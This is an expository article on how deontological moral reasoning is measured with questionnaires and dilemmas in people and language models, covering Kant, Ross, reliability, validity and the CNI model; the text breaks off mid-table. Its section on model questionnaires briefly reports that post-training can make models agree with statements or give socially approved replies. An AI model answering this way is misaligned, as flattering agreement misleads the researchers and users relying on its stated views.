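# Measuring deontological ethical reasoning in language models and humans with questionnaires

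## Deontological ethics and the basics of measuring it

Deontological ethics, or deontology, is the family of moral theories in which some acts are obligatory or forbidden for reasons other than their results. The name comes from *deon*, the Greek word for duty. Psychologists have tried to measure how far people think this way, with questionnaires made of general moral claims and with short stories that end in a hard choice. Since about 2020, AI researchers have given similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Interpreting a score from such a test requires knowing what deontology covers, which is more than the textbook version suggests, and what the answers can establish about the person or model that gave them.

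The rival view is consequentialism, on which only results make an act right or wrong. Utilitarianism is the version that counts everyone's welfare equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the disagreement with a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will die without organ transplants, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and giving them his organs. Suppose the killing would have no other important consequences, such as a scandal or a loss of trust in hospitals. A straightforward consequentialist must conclude that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, since one death is a better result than five. A deontologist holds that the surgeon must not do it.

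Deontologists of the familiar kind would refuse to kill the one patient even if this stopped two other surgeons from doing the same thing elsewhere. A consequentialist can also count violations of rights among the bad results, but even one who gives them great weight would kill the patient in this case, because that leads to fewer violations. Critics call the deontologist's refusal the paradox of deontology, and ask why someone who thinks violations are so bad wouldn't prefer fewer of them. The usual reply is that the duty not to kill applies to each agent's own acts and is not a goal of reducing killing in the world as a whole.

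### The main forms of deontology

Most people associate deontology with Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, and AI papers sometimes treat his version as the whole of it. Mougan and Brand (2023) chose Kant's version in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* because they considered no philosopher more essential to deontology. Kant called the supreme principle of morality the categorical imperative. He stated it in several ways, six by the count in *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative*, and two of them matter most here.

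The formula of universal law concerns maxims, personal policies of the form "I will do A in circumstances C to achieve E". It forbids acting on a maxim that one could not will everyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* divides the test into four steps: state the maxim, imagine it as a law of nature that governs all rational agents, ask whether such a world is conceivable, and ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world. The maxim of making a false promise to get money fails the third step. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the practice of promising that the maxim depends on would not exist. A policy of never helping others is conceivable as a universal law, but Kant thought that nobody could rationally will it. The resulting duty to help is looser than the duty not to make false promises,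 since it requires helping only sometimes and to some extent.

The formula of humanity requires us to treat the humanity in every person, ourselves included, always as an end and never merely as a means. We may still use people, as a passenger uses a taxi driver to cross town, because the driver can agree to the fare. But a passenger who secretly intends not to pay treats the driver merely as a means, because the driver has no chance to agree to giving a free ride.

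In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) rejected both Kant's exceptionless duties and the idea that producing good is the only duty. He listed several "prima facie duties", each of which counts for or against an act and gives way only to a weightier one: fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Beneficence and self-improvement are duties to produce good, so a follower of Ross can care about results and still be a deontologist. Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties. He held that a person must study the situation until they form a considered opinion, and he insisted that this is never more than an opinion.

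Other deontologists start from the rights of the person acted on, which limit what anyone may do to that person for the sake of a good result. In one influential version, the central right is that others may not use one's body, labour or talents without one's consent. This explains why many people condemn the surgeon in Transplant yet would let a bystander turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track where it kills one. The surgeon needs the healthy man's organs to save the five patients, but the bystander doesn't use the man on the other track, since turning the trolley would save the five workers even if he weren't there.

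Two further distinctions limit what deontological prohibitions cover. The first is between doing harm and allowing it. Holding a baby's head under water is killing it, while walking past a baby lying face down in a puddle is failing to save it, which is terrible but a different kind of act. The second is between intending harm and foreseeing it. This distinction underlies the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which forbids harm as an end or a means but can permit harm that is only foreseen. These distinctions and the appeal to rights can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the bystander turns the trolley because he hates the one worker, knowing that this will also save the five. He acts wrongly if his intention matters, but permissibly if all that matters is whether he used the worker.

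Special obligations are duties that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship or a past act. For example, a parent may save her own child instead of saving two strangers' children, and the usual explanation is that the child is hers.

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats contractualism as a form of deontology but argues that Scanlon's version looks more like an account of what moral claims are and how we know them. On that reading, it need not lead to deontology, and the economist John Harsanyi argued that the parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism.

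According to threshold deontology, a prohibition applies until the harm of obeying it becomes large enough. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. Absolutists such as Kant accept no threshold. It is hard to explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred, and in some versions of the view it varies with the seriousness of the wrong.

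### One lie, several deontological answers

An old example shows how far these forms diverge. A man who means to kill your friend demands to know where your friend is hiding, and only a confident lie will save your friend. In a 1797 essay, Kant held that you must answer truthfully. But Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, quotes an anonymous Kantian who had considered the case before Kant did and concluded that you must lie. Kant's own lectures in the 1770s had allowed untrue statements in certain extreme cases.

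Ross counted truthfulness as a duty of fidelity, because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie. He thought such a duty is outweighed when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, which would seem to permit lying to a killer to save a friend's life. A threshold deontologist would permit the lie only if saving a single life is enough to lift the ban on lying.

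Even Kant's two formulas may give different verdicts here. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, imagines a murderer who conceals his purpose and so assumes you do not know he is a murderer. He would believe your lie even if everybody lied to murderers, so the formula of universal law permits it. The formula of humanity forbids it, because people can consent only to what they know is happening, and a lie deceives only someone who does not know it is a lie. Korsgaard concludes that Kant described an ideal of how people should deal with one another, and that we need additional principles for dealing with evil.

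*Kantian Maxims and Lying* replies directly to Korsgaard, arguing that the formula of universal law also forbids the lie. Timmermann doubts any defence of the lie that rests on the murderer's deceit, since in the traditional story the pursuer arrives with his sword drawn, and it would be odd to permit lying to a devious killer but not to an honest one. Mougan and Brand write that Kant's formulas all lead to the same duties, but Korsgaard's argument makes that hard to assume, whoever turns out to be right about the lie.

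Suppose a questionnaire asks for agreement with "It is wrong to lie, even to save a life." Kant in 1797 would agree, but Ross and the anonymous Kantian would probably disagree. The item distinguishes deontologists from one another at least as much as it distinguishes them from consequentialists, so it is hard to represent all their views in a short test.

### Four things a test may capture

Researchers who have settled on a definition of deontology must still choose what to measure. Tests of moral thinking can capture at least four things, which coincide less often than one might expect.

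Tests of deontological reasoning can measure the principles someone accepts, their verdicts on particular cases, the reasons they give, or their skill at applying a theory. Researchers usually measure accepted principles with a statement scale, a questionnaire on which respondents rate their agreement with general moral claims. They measure verdicts with a dilemma battery, a set of short scenarios in which respondents judge or choose an act, and the pattern of choices is the score. To test skill at applying a theory, they may ask what Kant's formula of humanity implies about a given act and mark the answer right or wrong. Tests of AI systems often take the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can measure any of these four things.

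The Transplant case shows how they can differ. Imagine a utilitarian professor who has taught Kant for thirty years. She scores high on skill, rejects every deontological principle on the statement scale and, given the stipulations of the case, tells the surgeon to operate. Her brother, a nurse who has never heard of Kant, says the surgeon must not operate because people would stop going to hospital. He gives the verdict a deontologist would give, but his reason is about results. A neighbour also says no, because the healthy man is not a store of spare parts. A dilemma battery gives the nurse and the neighbour the same mark, even though their reasons differ.

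Ordinary respondents can also endorse principles that conflict with their verdicts on cases. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, point to considerable evidence that people often cannot tell by introspection which principles guide their judgments. Someone may like the principle that we should promote everyone's happiness but recoil from what it implies in Transplant. People who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not even tend to reject the deontological principles that conflict with them. Kahane and colleagues conclude that few people outside philosophy hold an ethical theory, and that their judgments approximate one to varying degrees and only in some respects. If that is right, a test of deontology in the general population measures a tendency, and asking "Are you a deontologist?" would be a poor way to detect it.

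### Items, factors and reliability

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, an item is one statement, question or scenario in a test. The construct is the trait or tendency that the test is meant to measure, here deontological reasoning. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from how the answers to different items correlate.

One tool for this is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among items. If people who object to breaking promises also tend to object to lying, but their answers on either topic only weakly predict how they rank family against strangers, the analysis may return one factor for honesty and another for special obligations. The researcher chooses these names based on the items that cluster together, and whether a cluster deserves the label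 "deontology" is a separate question.

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result across items, occasions and equivalent wordings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms. Internal consistency is agreement among the items of one test. Test-retest reliability is agreement between the results when the same respondent takes the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that differ in wording or layout but not in meaning, such as one that labels the answers with numbers and another that uses letters.

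The commonest statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)]

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i across respondents, Σσᵢ² is the sum of these item variances, and σₜ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. When items rise and fall together, the totals spread out far more than the separate item variances would suggest, the fraction shrinks, and alpha approaches 1. If all items have the same variance and their average correlation is r, the formula reduces to

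α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

When the average correlation between items is only 0.2, Cronbach's alpha is 0.56 for five items, 0.71 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. A researcher can thus raise alpha just by adding items that correlate just as weakly.

A test can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. If a test has two blocks of five items, and the items correlate at 0.6 within each block and not at all between blocks, it measures two unrelated traits, but its alpha is 0.78, which many journals would accept. A high alpha also does not show that scores will be the same next month, or that the items concern morality. Lin notes that a bias towards agreeable or socially approved answers can inflate alpha, because the bias pushes many items in the same direction. Alpha also depends on differences between respondents, so it cannot be calculated if a researcher runs one model repeatedly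 and gets identical answers every time.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. It is a property of that interpretation, not of the questionnaire. Lin therefore argues that good evidence for interpreting a scale's scores this way in humans does not carry over to language models. This raises the problem of measurement invariance, which is whether items relate to the construct in the same way in both groups.

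Several kinds of evidence bear on validity. Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct. A test made up entirely of trolley problems would cover deontology poorly, because it leaves out promises, gratitude and most of the other duties Ross listed. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weak or absent correlation with measures of different constructs, which a deontology scale would lack if it tracked little more than a habit of ticking "agree". Predictive evidence is whether scores predict something outside the test, such as whether high scorers keep a promise that has become hard to keep.

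Lin also draws on a stricter, causal account of validity, in which a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. Good correlations do not establish either condition, and for a language model these conditions are harder to show than correlations.

Random error in a test's scores weakens their correlation with everything else, so the observed correlation between a test and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. Lin gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, which could correlate at most about 0.63 with even a perfectly measured criterion. Established tests for humans commonly reach reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.90. A test can be reliable without being accurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

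### How a language model answers a questionnaire

To give a questionnaire item to a language model, a researcher writes a prompt, which usually contains instructions, the item and the permitted answers. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the procedure favours the more probable tokens. If the model gives "4" a probability of 60 per cent and "5" a probability of 40 per cent at temperature 1, the split becomes roughly 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and roughly 55 to 45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the procedure always picks "4". A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and at temperature 0 the researcher does not see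 that distribution. If the items follow one another in a single conversation, the model predicts later answers from a text that includes the earlier ones, so consistency between them may reflect the conversation more than any settled tendency.

The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which probably includes Kant, his critics and many discussions of trolley problems. Developers then adjust the model in post-training. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters prefer, and Lin warns that this can make a model inclined to agree with statements or give socially approved replies. Both stages may contribute to a "strongly agree" next to "It is wrong to break a promise". Developers also replace their models often, sometimes without changing the name, and the new version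 can answer an identical prompt differently.

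## The case for asking which principles people accept

Deontology is a view about moral principles, so an obvious way to measure it is to ask people which principles they accept. A statement scale doesn't need scenarios about runaway trolleys or murdered patients. People can complete it online in a few minutes, and can easily answer the same items again a month later.

Defenders of this approach also criticize the main alternative, which is to ask for verdicts on dilemmas. Teichmann, Melchior and Kosteletos (2025), in *German validation of three ethics questionnaires*, object that a verdict leaves the beliefs behind it unclear. The nurse and the neighbour, for example, both refuse to let the surgeon operate. A statement scale might separate them, because the neighbour would probably agree that some things must not be done to a person whatever the gain, and the nurse might not. Teichmann and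 colleagues add that researchers have altered the standard scenarios without explaining why, that details of the setting can sway the answers, and that the trolley problem resembles nothing in most people's lives. Kahane and colleagues complain that such dilemmas ignore utilitarianism's concern for everyone's welfare, and their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is a statement scale.

Teichmann and colleagues also call using dilemmas circular, because researchers choose a scenario to exemplify a principle and then use it to find out whether people hold that principle. This argument is less convincing, because anyone who writes a statement scale also decides in advance which sentences express deontology. A better argument is that accepting certain principles is a large part of being a deontologist. People may be bad at knowing which principles drive their verdicts, but they can say whether they accept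 "Some rules should never be broken".

### The scales and their items

The Multidimensional Ethics Scale, which Reidenbach and Robin introduced in 1988 in research on marketing ethics, is only partly a test of this kind. According to *The Consequentialist Scale* (Kosteletos, Zioga and colleagues, 2023), respondents read a scenario that ends with someone's action and then rate the action on several scales. The ratings are meant to reveal leanings towards justice, relativism, egoism, utilitarianism and deontology. The five scores correlate highly, so a deontology score may reflect little more than whether the respondent approved of the action.

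The Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ), which dates from 1980, uses no scenarios. In *Making Moral Judgments* (2020), its author, Forsyth, distinguishes idealism, a person's moral philosophy about actions that harm others, from relativism, their stance on whether moral standards are universal. EMERGE's *Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of survey measures, lists ten items for each. One idealism item states that risks to another person should never be tolerated, however small. One relativism item reads "What is ethical varies from one situation and society to another". *The Theory of Planned Behaviour doesn’t reveal ’attitude-behaviour’ gap*, a study of environmental behaviour that used a seven-point agreement scale, reports an alpha of 0.93 for idealism and 0.88 for relativism.

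Forsyth's theory combines the two scores into four types. Absolutists are high in idealism and low in relativism, exceptionists are low in both, situationists are high in both, and subjectivists are low in idealism and high in relativism. Forsyth compared absolutists to deontologists and exceptionists to utilitarians. *Individual differences in ethics positions* (O'Boyle and Forsyth, 2021) later shortened the questionnaire to the EPQ-5, which has five items for each dimension, and confirmed its two-factor structure in samples of 2,778 and 10,707 people. A typical item is "If an action could harm an innocent other, then it should not be done".

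It is debatable how much any of this concerns deontology. *The effects of idealism and relativism on the moral judgement* traces idealism to deontological thought and relativism to teleological thought, which judges acts by their ends. Teichmann and colleagues consider the connection tangential, and the content of the items supports their view. The idealism items above concern harm, which utilitarians also want to prevent, and not promises or gratitude. Most deontologists would also reject the idea that no risk to others is tolerable, since driving to work puts others at some risk.

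Jeffrey Robinson wrote the ten-item Consequentialist Scale for a 2012 thesis at the University of Toronto to measure deontological and utilitarian beliefs directly. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"). The five deontological items are, in substance:

- some rules should never be broken;
- causing someone harm is never morally justified;
- an act that violates society's most basic rules is wrong even if it does a great deal of good;
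- some aspects of humanity are sacred, and no possible gain justifies violating them;
- some rules and laws bind everyone in all circumstances.

The other five items express a severe form of utilitarianism. A respondent who agrees with all of them believes that rules and laws are irrelevant because only happiness matters, that people should follow rules only when doing so maximises happiness, and that they should ignore rules that fail to do so. The respondent also believes that maximising happiness is the only moral principle anyone needs and that people who fail to maximise it do wrong. Each half of the scale has its own score, so a respondent can score high on both or low on both.

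The Ethical Standards of Judgment Questionnaire (ESJQ), which Love, Salinas and Rotman published in 2020, has six items for consequentialism and six for formalism, its term for judging acts by rules. Respondents again use a five-point agreement scale. One consequentialism item is "When people disagree over ethical matters, I strive for workable compromises", and one formalism item is "Solutions to ethical problems are usually black and white". Striving for workable compromises does not seem to make someone a consequentialist. Ross, a deontologist, could have agreed with the item, and a utilitarian who knows which option does the most good has no obvious reason to compromise over it.

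Piazza and Landy (2013), in *Lean not on your own understanding*, asked about fourteen acts: lying, killing, assisted suicide, torture, stealing, incest, cannibalism, betrayal, deception, malicious gossip, breaking promises, breaking the law, treason and abortion. Respondents rated each act as never permissible (1 point), permissible if it does more good than bad (2 points) or obligatory if it does more good than bad (3 points). The score is the average, and a low average counts as deontological. Alpha was 0.85 among 290 American adults.

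This measure covers more kinds of wrongdoing than Robinson's and requires less abstract thought, but it has no response option for threshold deontologists, who think that lying is permissible when it does *much* more good than bad. Averaging the answers also hides how they vary. A person who absolutely forbids seven of the acts and considers the other seven obligatory when they do more good than bad gets 2.0, the same score as someone who chose "permissible" fourteen times.

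Piazza and Landy place everyone on a single scale from deontology to utilitarianism. For a different view, they cite Tanner, Medin and Iliev (2008), who wrote both deontological and consequentialist items.

Some evidence suggests that Piazza and Landy's scores measure what they are supposed to measure. If moral rules are God's commands, good results should not excuse breaking them. Respondents who believed more strongly that morality comes from God did give less utilitarian answers (a correlation of −0.48). Self-rated religiosity also predicted less utilitarian answers on thirteen of the fourteen acts, all except torture, where the correlation was only 0.04. In a second sample, 211 people judged eleven fairly ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger lying by the road. Belief in divine authority helped to explain religious people's verdicts in that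 sample too.

### How the scales performed in Germany and Greece

Teichmann and colleagues translated three of these scales into German and gave them to 263 people recruited through flyers, newsletters and social media. Their average age was 47, and about 60 per cent had a university degree. Four weeks later, 102 of them answered again. The table gives the average score on a scale from 1 to 5, Cronbach's alpha, and the agreement between the two occasions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

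| Subscale | Items | Mean | Alpha | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist Scale: deontology | 5 | 3.46 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Consequentialist Scale: utilitarianism | 5 | 1.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ESJQ: formalism | 6 | 2.41 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| ESJQ: consequentialism | 6 | 4.02 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| EPQ-5: idealism | 5 | 3.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| EPQ-5: relativism | 5 | 3.12 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The deontology subscale's alpha is below 0.70, the lower limit that Teichmann and colleagues themselves give. Its items correlate at 0.28 on average, so the formula in the previous section implies that an alpha of 0.80 would take about eleven such items. The retest reliability is higher, but it describes the average of two administrations. The equivalent for a single administration is about 0.77. People seem to have fairly steady opinions about each of the five statements, even though their answers to different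 statements are only weakly correlated.

The ESJQ did badly. Three of its twelve items, including the two quoted above, had almost no correlation with the rest of their subscale, and a fourth, which describes ethical solutions as "some shade of gray", correlated only weakly. Teichmann and colleagues identified these items but kept them, along with every item of the other two scales.

They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the answers fit a structure specified in advance. Two indices of fit, the CFI and TLI, should exceed 0.95, and two measures of error should be low, with the RMSEA below 0.06 and the SRMR below 0.08. The ESJQ missed all four targets by a wide margin, with a CFI of 0.67. The Consequentialist Scale met only the SRMR target, and its CFI was 0.90. The EPQ-5 met two of the four, including the CFI target (0.954), but missed the RMSEA target (0.073). Teichmann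 and colleagues call the Consequentialist Scale's fit acceptable and the EPQ-5's excellent, which is generous given that neither met all four of their own thresholds.

The correlations between scales are more troubling than the alphas. Utilitarianism on the Consequentialist Scale and consequentialism on the ESJQ were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.03). The same people tended to reject the first (mean 1.88), because hardly anyone thinks rules are irrelevant, and to endorse the second (mean 4.02), because nearly everyone likes a workable compromise.

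The two measures of rule-based thinking, deontology and formalism, did better, with a correlation of 0.31. Dividing this by the square root of the product of their alphas gives an estimate of 0.48 for perfectly reliable versions, which still leaves most of the variation in each unexplained by the other. Deontology correlated more strongly with EPQ-5 idealism, at 0.48 before correction and 0.64 after. Robinson's deontological items may therefore measure aversion to harm more than respect for rules, and the item on never causing harm could easily belong to the EPQ.

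They also barely correlated with relativism (−0.05), although one of them states that some rules are universal. Absolutists and situationists both tended towards higher deontology scores, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.17. If absolutists were the EPQ's deontologists, the gap should be larger, because situationists share their idealism but reject universal standards. The four-way classification is also crude. Teichmann and colleagues split the sample at the median of each dimension, so a person's type depended on who else had taken the survey. Of the 263 people, 69 fell exactly on a median and got no type.

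Deontology scores rose with age (0.30) and religiosity (0.31), as Teichmann and colleagues had predicted. People with some experience of philosophy scored lower, perhaps because they had seen more counterexamples to statements containing "never", but the study did not test this explanation.

Kosteletos and colleagues had already tried the Consequentialist Scale on 415 Greek speakers aged 18 to 67. They used exploratory factor analysis, which derives the structure from the answers, and found three factors instead of Robinson's two. The five deontological items formed one factor, though a loose one (alpha 0.58). The utilitarian items split into a factor of three items about dropping rules that fail to maximise happiness (alpha 0.78) and a factor of two items about a duty to maximise happiness (alpha 0.53). The split makes sense, because someone may have little respect for rules and still not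 think that everyone must maximise happiness.

The factor structure differed by age. Robinson's two factors reappeared among the 215 people aged 36 or under. Among the 198 older people, the item condemning those who fail to maximise happiness separated from the other four utilitarian items. "Some rules should never be broken", perhaps the plainest deontological item on the scale, also loaded only weakly on the deontology factor in the older group (0.27, against 0.58 in the younger group). Kosteletos and colleagues kept all ten items. They suggest that older people have stricter and more carefully considered moral beliefs and so notice finer differences between statements, but they tested neither idea.

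Alpha for the deontology half was 0.58 in Greece, 0.65 in Germany and 0.74 in an American sample of 1,205. For Robinson's original study, Kosteletos and colleagues report both 0.64 and 0.69. The utilitarian half has usually been more internally consistent. The deontology half's lower consistency may not be a fault in its items, since they cover harm, sacredness and social rules, while the utilitarian items repeat a single idea about happiness.

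### The trouble with "never" and "always"

All five of Robinson's deontological items rule out exceptions. A person who disagrees with them may reject the idea of duty, or may accept many duties and reject only the word "never". Ross, for example, would probably score low. The objection is that the scale measures absolutism, and perhaps a general taste for certainty.

Blankenship, Craig and Machacek (2021), in *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning*, tested how absolute words such as "always" affect agreement. They took statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and made two versions of each. In one version, for example, it is "always" wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing, and in the other "there are times" when the respondent thinks it is wrong. Participants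 also completed deontology measures, including Piazza and Landy's fourteen items, which the researchers did not reword.

In the first study, with 153 Americans, people low in deontology agreed less with the absolute versions than with the milder ones (averaging 3.67 and 4.0 on a six-point scale), while people high in deontology agreed about equally with both. This group difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). A second study with 400 students found a clearer effect, with low scorers averaging 4.4 for the absolute versions and 5.07 for the milder ones. The effect came from the items on harm and fairness in the first study, but was largest for loyalty, authority and purity in the second.

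These experiments cannot separate a dislike of rigid language from disagreement with a rigid claim. "It is always wrong" is a stronger claim than "there are times when it is wrong", so a careful reader has good reason to agree with it less often. The second study provides stronger evidence. In it, Piazza and Landy's measure, scored so that high means deontological, had a correlation of 0.34 with a dogmatism scale in which only three of the twenty items contain absolute words. People who score as deontologists seem to be somewhat more certain of their opinions in general.

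Blankenship and colleagues also give the best defense of the scales' rigid wording. They understand deontological reasoning as rigid, so they think rigid wording suits it, and that people who agree that some rules should never be broken do so because that is how they see the world. This defense works for absolutists such as Kant, but not for Ross or threshold deontologists, for whom a low score remains ambiguous.

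Blankenship and colleagues propose comparing the original items with softer ones, such as "Some rules should occasionally be broken". But someone who thinks some rules are absolute and others are not can consistently accept both. A better alternative might be "Some rules should be kept even when breaking them would do somewhat more good", which a threshold deontologist could accept but a straightforward utilitarian could not.

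Another version of the objection is that the scales measure agreeableness. If that means the personality trait of being kind and cooperative, the evidence is mixed. In Germany, it correlated at only 0.02 with deontology scores. In Piazza and Landy's first study, agreeableness independently predicted utilitarian thinking, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25 in absolute value, close to the 0.31 for belief in divine authority.

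If agreeableness means a habit of ticking "agree", it could inflate scores on the Consequentialist Scale. Neither half has reverse-scored items, so someone with this habit would score high on both. Kosteletos and colleagues found a group of 140 people with the highest utilitarian scores and middling deontology scores. They describe this group as having strong moral beliefs, but some of its members may just tend to agree with statements. The German sample showed little sign of this habit, since most people firmly rejected the utilitarian items and the two halves had a slight negative correlation (−0.16).

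### Few attempts with language models

A habit of agreeing would matter more in a language model, because post-training can encourage it. However, no published study appears to have tested a model with the EPQ or the Multidimensional Ethics Scale, and the same may be true of the other scales in this section. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) cites Forsyth's 1980 paper, but that does not show that the benchmark includes his items. The discussion of morality in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, deals mainly with Moral Foundations instruments. These measure which topics a respondent treats as moral, but reveal little about whether the respondent thinks good results can justify breaking a rule.

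A few studies come close to asking models which principles they accept. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gave models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale with only "agree" and "disagree" as answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked each model to describe its ethical processing and place itself within three ethical frameworks. That is close to asking "Are you a deontologist?", and a model that has learned from many philosophy texts could answer fluently even if its answer didn't match its other judgments.

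*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to be wary of direct questions. The study estimated a utility function, a mathematical description of preferences, for each model and compared the "ideal" answers it implied with the model's direct ratings of general ethical propositions. Most models' direct ratings were less supportive of using personal data without consent for society's benefit, and of restricting individual autonomy to improve overall welfare, than their estimated ideals were, so their stated principles protected individual rights more than their estimated preferences did. One small model, Llama 3.2-1b, answered 0 to every proposition, which looks like strong disagreement, but its estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8, much nearer to neutral.

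## The case for inferring deontology from choices in dilemmas

In both people and language models, stated principles sometimes fail to match other judgments, and this is the main reason for measuring deontology with dilemmas. Most people speak their native language correctly without being able to explain its grammar, and they may likewise apply moral principles that they could not put into words. A researcher can infer those principles from the pattern of choices across a series of dilemmas.

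Dilemmas also avoid some problems with statement scales. Nobody has to decide how literally to take the word "never". A follower of Ross, who would disagree with most of Robinson's items, can still show that rules matter to him by refusing to break one for a modest gain.

Some evidence suggests that choices contain information that stated principles miss. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) pooled six studies in which people completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and also responded to dilemmas. People who said they accepted harming someone for the greater good were not noticeably more sensitive to overall results than other people (a correlation of 0.06), but they were less sensitive to norms against harm (−0.44). A researcher using only the scale might have mistaken a willingness to break rules for a concern with everyone's welfare. Choices in dilemmas are still answers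 about hypothetical situations, though, and respondents may be wrong about what they would do.

### What a single choice leaves open

In a sacrificial dilemma, the respondent decides whether to harm one person to prevent greater harm to others. Examples include Transplant and the switch version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander chooses whether to turn the trolley. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five workers is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Researchers have traditionally scored pushing him as utilitarian and refusing as deontological.

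But people who refuse to push the man get the same score whatever their reasons, as the nurse and the neighbour did. One may think killing is wrong, another may not much care what happens to five strangers, and a third may dislike intervening in anything. Choosing to push him is just as ambiguous. People with more psychopathic traits are more willing to do it, and the traditional scoring counts them as more utilitarian, though it seems more likely that they mind killing him less.

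Gawronski and Ng use a reversed footbridge case to separate respect for the norm from reluctance to act. The man is already falling, his body would stop the trolley, and the respondent could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone committed to protecting the man would refuse to push him in the original case and would grab his arm in this one. Someone who prefers not to act would do nothing in either case. Neither person would push the man in the original case, so it cannot distinguish them, and adding more cases with the same structure would not help. A factor analysis of one set of 12 such dilemmas found only one factor.

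### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013) dealt with part of this problem by adapting process dissociation, a technique from memory research, to two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act produces the better overall result, so a utilitarian accepts it and a deontologist rejects it. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act produces the worse result, so both reject it. An example would be a footbridge case in which pushing the man saves only five suitcases.

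Suppose that a respondent's answer depends on overall results with probability U. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − U, it ignores results. The respondent then rejects the harm with probability D and accepts it with probability 1 − D. Someone whose answer depends on results rejects the harm only in congruent dilemmas, so the two rates of rejection are:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

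P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose one person rejects harm in 90 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. A second person rejects harm half the time in both kinds, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.5. A traditional battery contains only incongruent dilemmas, so it would give them identical scores, even though only the first person distinguishes between saving lives and saving suitcases.

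D is undefined when U equals 1, because the formula then divides by zero. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to exclude five people across two experiments because all their answers were utilitarian.

A more serious limitation is that every dilemma in the procedure is about whether to commit a harmful act. Someone who always prefers to do nothing will reject the harmful act every time and get the highest possible D. So although process dissociation separates concern for results from rejection of harm, it does not show whether people reject harm out of respect for a norm or out of reluctance to act.

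### The CNI model

The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds dilemmas in which a norm requires action. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each basic scenario comes in four versions. Two involve a proscriptive norm, which forbids the act, and two involve a prescriptive norm, which requires it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

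In one scenario, the respondent is the director of a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In the proscriptive versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug whose side effects will kill her. In the prescriptive versions, she will die of the virus unless the director lets her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, which may spread the infection. Depending on the version, the virus either kills children and old people or causes severe stomach cramps.

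The model arranges the possible answers in a tree. With probability C, the respondent does whatever has the better overall result. If not, with probability N the respondent does what the norm requires. If neither applies, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The probability of acting in each version is the sum of the probabilities of the branches that end in action. The last column uses C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6.

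| Choice | Danger to others | Results favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug | Death | Acting | Not acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.468 |
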